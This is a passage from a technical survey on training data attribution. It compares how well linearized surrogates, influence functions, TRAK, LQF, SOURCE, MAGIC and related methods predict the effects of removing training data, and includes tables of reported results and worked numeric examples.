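Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, report clear evidence that fine-tuning is not linear. They fine-tuned the image networks of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on eight tasks, including recognizing cars, textures and traffic signs. They then put the fine-tuned weights into the expansion around the pretrained weights. Accuracy fell substantially for networks of every size, whereas it would have barely changed if fine-tuning were linear.

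Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained the linear model directly, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The table gives average accuracies on single tasks. All figures outside the pretrained column are rough estimates. They come from dividing the reported accuracy of models that combine all eight tasks by that same accuracy expressed as a share of single-task performance.

| CLIP image network | Pretrained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Fine-tuned weights in the expansion (%) | Linear model trained directly (%) |
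|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48 | 93 | 70 | 90 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55 | 94 | 76 | 95 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64 | 96 | 84 | 95 |

So a linear model can do these tasks with the pretrained features, but fine-tuning the network leads to a different solution. A kernel's accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning is linear.

By these estimates, the expansion recovered about 47%, 54% and 61% of the improvement from fine-tuning, so two of the three networks would have passed Malladi and colleagues' 50% threshold for linearization. The two papers reach opposite conclusions partly because they use different standards. For attribution, an expansion that misses about half of the improvement describes the whole run poorly. It could still be accurate over the much shorter distance between two fine-tuned networks, but neither paper tested this.

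In the comparison most relevant to whether pretraining helps, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained the same architectures on the same tasks from random weights. For ViT-B/32, ordinary training reached 48.5% and the linear model 27.8%, a far larger gap than with pretrained weights. ViT-B/16 was similar, at 40.6% and 24.7%. For the largest network the linear model did better, but only because ordinary training reached just 18%. Pretraining therefore makes the starting features much more useful to a linear model. This comparison doesn't measure whether pretraining also makes the surrogate better at predicting the effects of removing data.

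### Changing the network so that the linear model works

Instead of hoping that fine-tuning is linear, a developer can fine-tune the linear model itself and use it in place of the network. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020), in *LQF*, short for Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning, made this competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on many image tasks. They expanded a ResNet-50 around weights pretrained on ImageNet and made several changes:

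- Squared loss replaces cross-entropy. The linear model has no normalization layers to limit its outputs, which can grow so large that training with cross-entropy becomes unstable.
- Leaky ReLU replaces ReLU. A linear model can never switch on a ReLU unit that starts off, but a leaky ReLU always passes a small signal.
- A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights gives the loss a single minimum.
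- Preconditioning rescales each step to suit the curvature of the loss. Ordinary training tends to move into regions where the curvature is more even, but the linear model's curvature never changes.

Squared loss made the most difference to accuracy, followed by preconditioning. The table shows test errors for ordinary fine-tuning, LQF, linearization without these changes, and training only the last layer. The bottom four rows are in order of increasing distance from ImageNet, as ranked by Achille and colleagues.

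| Dataset | Ordinary (%) | LQF (%) | Plain linearization (%) | Last layer only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 20.5 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Aircraft | 14.5 | 34.5 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 47.3 |

LQF nearly matches ordinary fine-tuning on tasks close to ImageNet, and tends to beat it when each class has only a few examples. On aircraft and cars, LQF makes more than twice as many errors. Pretraining on ImageNet presumably gives the network few features for telling one car model from another, so ordinary fine-tuning has to learn them and a linear model can't. Changing how the network summarizes its last feature map cut the error on cars to 16.3%, which suggests that the map already contained some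 of the missing information but the original summary didn't capture it.

For influence estimates, LQF's great advantage is that its loss is quadratic. One Newton step then gives the exact new minimum after removing an example, however large the effect. Up to a small correction, the change in the output on x is the model's error on example i multiplied by

g(x)ᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹gᵢ

where F is the curvature of the squared loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as TRAK's score, with the error in place of 1 − pᵢ. In practice the estimate isn't exact, because F is too large to invert and Achille and colleagues approximate it layer by layer.

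The single minimum also removes the warm-start gap that Bae and colleagues measured. Achille and colleagues saw this benefit when they added training images of indoor scenes in stages. When LQF continued from its previous weights, it did about as well as the best alternative, fine-tuning an ordinary network from the pretrained weights each time. Ordinary fine-tuning did substantially worse when it continued from its previous weights. So the warm-start gap can matter in fine-tuning too, even though every fresh run begins at the same pretrained point.

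The LQF paper tested its influence estimates by scoring each training image in a flower dataset by how much removing it was predicted to change the outputs on a validation set. Retraining without the highest-scoring images hurt accuracy more than retraining without the lowest-scoring ones. This supports the overall ranking, but it doesn't check the predicted effect of removing any single image. The retraining also used the LQF model, so the test doesn't show whether the estimates hold for an ordinary fine-tuned network. This doesn't matter to a developer who deploys the LQF model, because that model is already linear.

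### Why TRAK's score on BERT doesn't settle the question

TRAK had a higher LDS for BERT fine-tuned on QNLI than for image networks trained from scratch. The two settings differ in many ways, including the architecture, the data and the number of networks used to compute the scores, so the comparison doesn't show that linearity caused the higher LDS.

Part of the difference comes from seed noise, which lowers the CIFAR-10 score much more than the QNLI score. The fine-tuning runs may well vary less because they start from shared weights, but training can be this consistent without being linear.

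Two other results make linearity a doubtful explanation. QNLI is one of the tasks on which Malladi and colleagues found no consistent kernel behaviour, although they used a different model and far less data. TRAK also scored lower on fine-tuned GPT-2 than on any of those image networks.

A controlled comparison would train one architecture on one task from both pretrained and random weights, using the same training subsets for both. The CLIP networks and tasks that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used would be a natural choice. Each subset would need enough runs from each starting point to measure seed noise separately for the two, and TRAK would need the same number of networks for both. Refitting the surrogate on each subset, instead of adding up scores, would separate linearization error from the error of assuming that effects are additive. The study would also have to compare the predicted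 and actual sizes of the changes. Networks trained from scratch usually fit a small dataset less well, so the comparison should include several training lengths and, where possible, pairs of networks with similar accuracy.

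## How can the approximation be tested, and what can replace it where it fails?

A developer who can't retrain a network can still check its surrogate with three tests that take little compute and use only the trained network, its data and its saved checkpoints. Failing any of them is evidence against the surrogate, but passing all three doesn't show that it predicts the results of retraining.

### Tests that need no retraining

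The test that takes the least compute checks whether the surrogate predicts small changes near the final weights θ*. It uses a second checkpoint θ′, such as one saved shortly before training ended, and follows the straight line from θ* to θ′. At a fraction s of the way, it compares the network's output, f(x; θ* + s(θ′ − θ*)), with the expansion's value, f(x; θ*) + s·g(x)·(θ′ − θ*), where g(x) contains the gradient features. For each input, this takes one gradient and one forward pass per point on the line.

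The error should be measured relative to the change in the output, since any expansion looks accurate if the output barely changes. Suppose the two-weight network f(x) = a·relu(bx) has final weights a = 2, b = 1 and an earlier checkpoint at a = 1.75, b = 0.75. Moving from the final weights to the checkpoint lowers the output at x = 1 by 0.688, while the expansion predicts a drop of 0.750, an error of 9%. Halfway to the checkpoint, the error is 4%. When the relative error grows in proportion to the distance, as it does here, the missing second-order term accounts for most of the error.

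The checkpoint should be about as far from θ* as retraining would move the weights. A network trained from a different random start is a poor choice because it typically lies in a different basin. Even a well-chosen checkpoint tests the approximation in only one direction, and removing data may move the weights in another.

A test that takes slightly more compute measures how much the kernel changes late in training. It computes the gradient features of a few hundred examples at several late checkpoints and tracks both the kernel distance, which ignores scale, and the scale itself. The test also concerns small changes near θ*. If the kernel is still changing quickly, the expansion can be accurate only over a short distance.

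A kernel that has stopped changing is weak evidence that the surrogate will predict retraining, because the features of any network that converges eventually stop changing. In the two-feature model from the section on lazy training, the kernel settles at every value of α, but at α = 0.01 the refitted surrogate's error was almost as large as the effect of removing example A. Testing whether features depend on the data requires training a second network on a different subset and comparing the two final kernels. The baseline for that comparison is the distance between the final kernels of two networks trained on the same data with different seeds.

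The third test checks whether the surrogate reproduces the network it came from. It leaves out the baseline f(x;θ*), because including it would make the test trivial, refits the surrogate on the full training set, and compares its outputs with the network's on each held-out input. Engel and colleagues ran this kind of comparison using Kendall's τ. Adding a measure of absolute error would help, because τ depends only on order. Most of the computation goes into the kernel on the whole training set, and random projection greatly reduces it.

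### Retraining on a few subsets

To test whether the surrogate predicts retrained networks, we retrain the network on subsets S of the training data, each time from the same starting weights and with the same random choices, and call the final weights θ_S. We also refit the surrogate on each S and call its predicted weights θ̂_S. For each test input, we then compare the retrained network's output, the expansion evaluated at the actual weights θ_S, and the expansion evaluated at θ̂_S, which is the surrogate's prediction.

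Writing f̂ for the expansion, the surrogate's error splits exactly into two parts:

f̂(x;θ̂_S) − f(x;θ_S) = [f̂(x;θ_S) − f(x;θ_S)] + [f̂(x;θ̂_S) − f̂(x;θ_S)]

The first bracket is the feature-change error. It is zero if the gradient features of x stay the same along the line from θ* to θ_S. The second is the weight error, which comes from predicting the wrong final weights.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. In each case the network's output is 2.00 when trained on all the data.

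| Invented case | Retrained output | Expansion at the real new weights | Surrogate's prediction | Feature-change error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.80 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| B | 1.40 | 1.85 | 1.80 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.85 | 1.40 | +0.45 | −0.45 |

Cases A and B have the same total error but need different remedies. In case A, the expansion would be accurate if it had the right weights, so a method that better predicts where training ends could fix it. In case B, even the exact weights don't help, because the features of x have changed. In case C, the prediction is perfect only by luck, but it would pass an ordinary comparison with retrained outputs.

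In the two-feature model with α = 0.01, the retrained output at (1, 0) is 0.007 after example A is removed. The expansion gives −0.832 at the retrained weights, and the surrogate refitted from the original starting weights predicts 0.999. The feature-change error is therefore −0.839, and the weight error is +1.831. At α = 10, both errors are smaller than 0.002 in magnitude.

A large weight error can occur because the surrogate starts in the wrong place, ignores the optimizer or trains for longer than the network did. Frozen features can also cause it, as they do at α = 0.01, because the surrogate uses the old features of the training examples to compute how the weights will change. The split therefore isolates only the direct effect of feature change on the output being predicted.

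Ten retrained networks can be enough for this test, because each one gives a separate comparison for every test input. Estimating an LDS takes more, and Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, ran a similar test on methods that follow the training run. They left one example out of a single training step, reran the remaining steps and compared the actual and predicted changes in the weights. Once the formula matched the optimizer, nearly all the error in a small network trained on handwritten digits came from predicting the wrong weights. Higher-order effects on the output were consistently small. But leaving an example out of one step is a tiny change, and the feature-change error is presumably larger when half the data is removed.

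### Approximate unrolling

If the weight error dominates, the natural remedy is to use information about the training run. Unrolled differentiation does this by computing the derivative of the network's final weights with respect to example m's weight in the loss. If example m gets slightly more weight, it pushes the network's weights a little further along its own gradient each time it appears in a batch. Every later step multiplies that push by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. Adding up what remains of all the pushes at the end of training gives the derivative. This method doesn't require the network to have converged or the loss to have a unique minimum, but computing the derivative directly requires the weights from every step.

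Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, made this cheaper with a method called SOURCE. They split training into a few segments and treat the average gradient, the average curvature and the learning rate as constant within each. The sum over steps then has a closed form. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies the example's average gradient by

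(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

and shrinks any push left over from earlier segments by a factor of e^(−ηKσ).

For example, when ηK = 100, the multiplier in a steep direction with σ = 1 is almost exactly 1/σ = 1, as in the influence-function formula, and the segment erases pushes from earlier segments. In a flat direction with σ = 0.001, the multiplier is about 95 instead of 1/σ = 1,000, because training hasn't lasted long enough for the example to have its full effect. About 90% of any earlier push survives in that direction.

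With one segment, the formula is close to an influence function with damping 1/(ηK). In the flat direction above, this gives a factor of 1/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 91. Damping therefore roughly accounts for the limited length of training, though it can look like a numerical fix.

SOURCE approximates the curvature layer by layer with EK-FAC. It takes as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints, which was at most six in the experiments. A variant averages the weights within each segment, which reduces the multiplier to the number of segments, usually two or three.

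Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with TRAK and other methods on eight tasks, using the LDS with half the data removed. SOURCE did best on every task when scores came from a single training run, and on all but CIFAR-10 when they came from ten. Its advantage was especially large for networks trained for only three epochs, and for networks trained on one dataset and then another, where the goal was to attribute outputs to the first dataset. TRAK's formula cannot represent two stages of training, so the researchers pooled the two datasets when they applied it.

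SOURCE differs from TRAK in several ways, including random projection, so comparing their results doesn't show which difference matters. The comparison with EK-FAC influence functions is cleaner because SOURCE approximates the curvature in the same way and mainly adds information about the training run. SOURCE also outperformed EK-FAC influence functions when both used a single run, so some of the error in methods based on the final weights comes from ignoring the training path.

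### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC computes the unrolled derivative exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the final output as a function of the data weights, and work backward from the end of training:

1. Compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the final weights.
2. At the last training step, compute how giving each example in the batch slightly more weight would have changed the update, and so the output.
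3. Convert the gradient with respect to the state after that step into a gradient with respect to the state before it. The state includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights.
4. Repeat back to the first step, adding up each example's contributions.

Storing every state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the others. Attributing one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for the CIFAR-10 model. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer for a single output. But their running time hardly grows with the number of outputs, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so MAGIC becomes slower somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs.

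MAGIC's lead over earlier methods was even larger than on CIFAR-10 when Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, and removed 1% of this data. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the effects nearly correctly, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by a factor of ten or more.

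MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so a developer may have to change how a network is trained before applying MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust some of their own procedures, for example by adding a constant inside the square root in Adam's update. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, which leaves out the effect of the data used in those steps.

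Long training runs are also difficult for MAGIC. *MathaMAGICal* applied it to an 86-million-parameter language model that learned arithmetic from scratch over 30,518 steps. The gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At a steady 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, beyond the range of single-precision numbers, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size prevented the overflow, but the LDS was then only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, too low to distinguish from chance with 12 subsets each. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. The long run used an ordinary training recipe, and the stronger smoothing that the researchers tried stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

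### Many outputs at once

Chen and colleagues' sketched metadifferentiation reduces the computation needed to explain many outputs. A backward pass through training can start from any weighted combination of the outputs' gradients and returns the same combination of their influence scores. With 500 outputs, a developer can run backward passes on 50 well-chosen combinations and use the results to estimate each output's scores. Each backward pass also requires a forward pass of derivatives through training, which measures how strongly every output's unknown scores overlap with the combination just computed.

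The best combinations depend on the goal. To minimize the total squared error, Chen and colleagues follow the directions in which the outputs' gradients are largest. For a high average LDS, they rescale the outputs so that each counts equally. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, the method for squared error missed the true scores by only 16% overall, but its LDS was 0.34, compared with 0.45 for the method for LDS. Its LDS was lower because a few outputs with large scores dominate the total error.

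The table gives the LDS of the second method for 500 outputs. The last row is MAGIC, with one pass per output.

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |

Cutting the passes by 90% therefore lowers the score by more than half. Chen and colleagues didn't test TRAK, so the nearest comparison is the 0.25 that earlier methods scored on CIFAR-10 in the MAGIC experiments, which used a similar network and the same removal fraction but different test images. Each backward pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 50 passes take as much as 150 to 250 runs, before counting the forward passes. That is more than TRAK usually needs, so the sketched method is most attractive when a developer wants to explain one particular network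 and has enough compute for hundreds of runs.

### What remains linear

MAGIC's derivative is exact for an infinitesimal change in the data weights. Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, and MAGIC predicts the effect by extrapolating linearly from the derivative. For a group of examples, it adds up their separate scores, as TRAK does.

MAGIC's predictions, like summed leave-one-out scores, fail badly for duplicates. For example, suppose a one-parameter model starts at an output of zero and trains on two identical examples with label 1. With squared loss and gradient flow, its output after time t is 1 − e^(−wt), where w is the total weight of the two examples. At t = 3 with both present (w = 2), the output is 0.998, and its derivative with respect to each example's weight is 0.007. MAGIC would predict that removing both examples lowers the output by 0.015, but the output actually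 falls to zero.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) criticizes additive methods for this reason and adds higher-order terms. The method replaces each data weight with a random complex number times a variable z and carries the first few powers of z through the whole training run. The coefficients of z, z² and z³ summarize the first-, second- and third-order effects of the data in one random direction. Combining many directions gives a prediction for any small set of removed examples, without requiring the developer to choose the output in advance.

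Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition the paper calls stability. The computation required grows with the inverse square of the target error. The only experiments use a very small language model trained on names, with a modified optimizer and smoother activations. In one, Gunn removed all 18 names containing an "x" and predicted the loss on "max". Quadratic and cubic predictions were more accurate than the linear one. But adding terms can improve the prediction only slowly. In the duplicate example, a cubic expansion predicts a drop of 0.15, and it takes ten terms to reach 0.95.

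### How much of TRAK's error comes from its expansion point

MAGIC and TRAK both add up one score per example, so additivity can't explain the gap between them. If predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 means that a linear function of the data weights explains about 92% of the variance in the retrained outputs, while the earlier methods' 0.25 corresponds to about 6%. So when 1% of the data is removed, at most about 8% of the variance is lost to nonlinearity in the effect of the data. Nearly all of the earlier methods' shortfall comes from scores that differ from the true derivative.

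That can't all be attributed to linearizing at the final weights, because TRAK also uses random projection and drops terms from its own formula. The MAGIC experiments also retrained with the same seed, so they test predictions about one particular network. TRAK's formula doesn't include the order of the data or the other random choices in that run, and averaging it over several networks estimates typical behaviour instead.

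The effect of an individual example can depend heavily on the training run. When *MathaMAGICal* scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlations between the scores were at most 0.09.

TRAK's formula also leaves out the optimizer. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and compared two formulas that both follow the training run. The formula that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the true effects, and the one that modelled AdamW had 0.73. Correcting for the optimizer isn't always enough. In a small digit classifier, the corrected formula's correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 0.21 at 0.001. Deng and colleagues found that errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. They also derived an estimate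 of each example's error that needs no retraining, and its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89.

These results apply to small removals. MAGIC's scores fall as more data is removed, and its experiments remove much less than the usual TRAK benchmark, which removes half. When half the data is removed, nonlinearity in the data weights could account for much more of the error.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a network

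Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that influence functions shouldn't be rejected because they score poorly against individual retrained networks. Training on a dataset with random seeds produces a distribution of networks, and they want attribution to predict how that distribution changes when an example is removed. The LDS, when it averages over seeds, tests only predictions of the change in average output, but removing an example can also change the variance or the whole shape of the distribution. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average most, while removing a different one changed the distribution most, mainly by making the outputs more variable.

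On this view, leave-one-out retraining is a valid but very noisy test. Suppose removing an example shifts the average output by 0.01, and outputs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the shift with a standard error of 0.005 would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. A method's failure to match a handful of runs is therefore only weak evidence that it has the shift wrong.

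They also derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss. Let r be the derivative of the weights with respect to how much example m is downweighted. Each training step multiplies r by I − ηH and adds a multiple of the example's gradient if the example is in the batch. As the weights settle at a local minimum, r settles where these two effects balance. There, Hr equals the example's gradient, and solving for r gives the influence-function formula. Different seeds can end at different minima, so each trained network is shifted by its own influence estimate. The shifted networks are an approximate sample of networks trained without the example.

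The proof has several conditions:

- The second derivatives of the loss and the gradient of the removed example's loss are bounded and don't change abruptly as the weights move.
- The learning rate shrinks toward zero, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.
- The weights and r stay bounded during training.
- The run converges to a local minimum and not to a saddle point, where r would diverge.
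- At the minimum, the removed example's gradient has no component in directions where the total loss is flat.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima stay above some positive number.
- Gradient flow that starts near a minimum converges fast enough.

Even then, the formula leaves out any part of r in the flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the effect of this omission on a small regression network that predicts concrete strength. The missing part barely affected the outputs, and late in training the influence estimates correlated at about 0.9 with those from full unrolling.

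A second derivation assumes that the trained weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. As the distribution concentrates on the global minima, influence functions give the best small shift from the original distribution to the one that results from removing a training example. This requires, among other conditions, that the removed example have the same loss at every global minimum.

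Both derivations remove the assumption that critics of influence functions most often object to, but they don't cover the networks TRAK is usually applied to. A classifier trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay violates the boundedness condition once it fits its training set, because its weights keep growing. The formula also uses the network's full Hessian, including the second derivatives that TRAK's surrogate drops. And the result concerns an infinitesimal change, so every run stays at the minimum it had reached. Removing half the data can move a run to a different minimum, where the correction computed at the original minimum doesn't apply.
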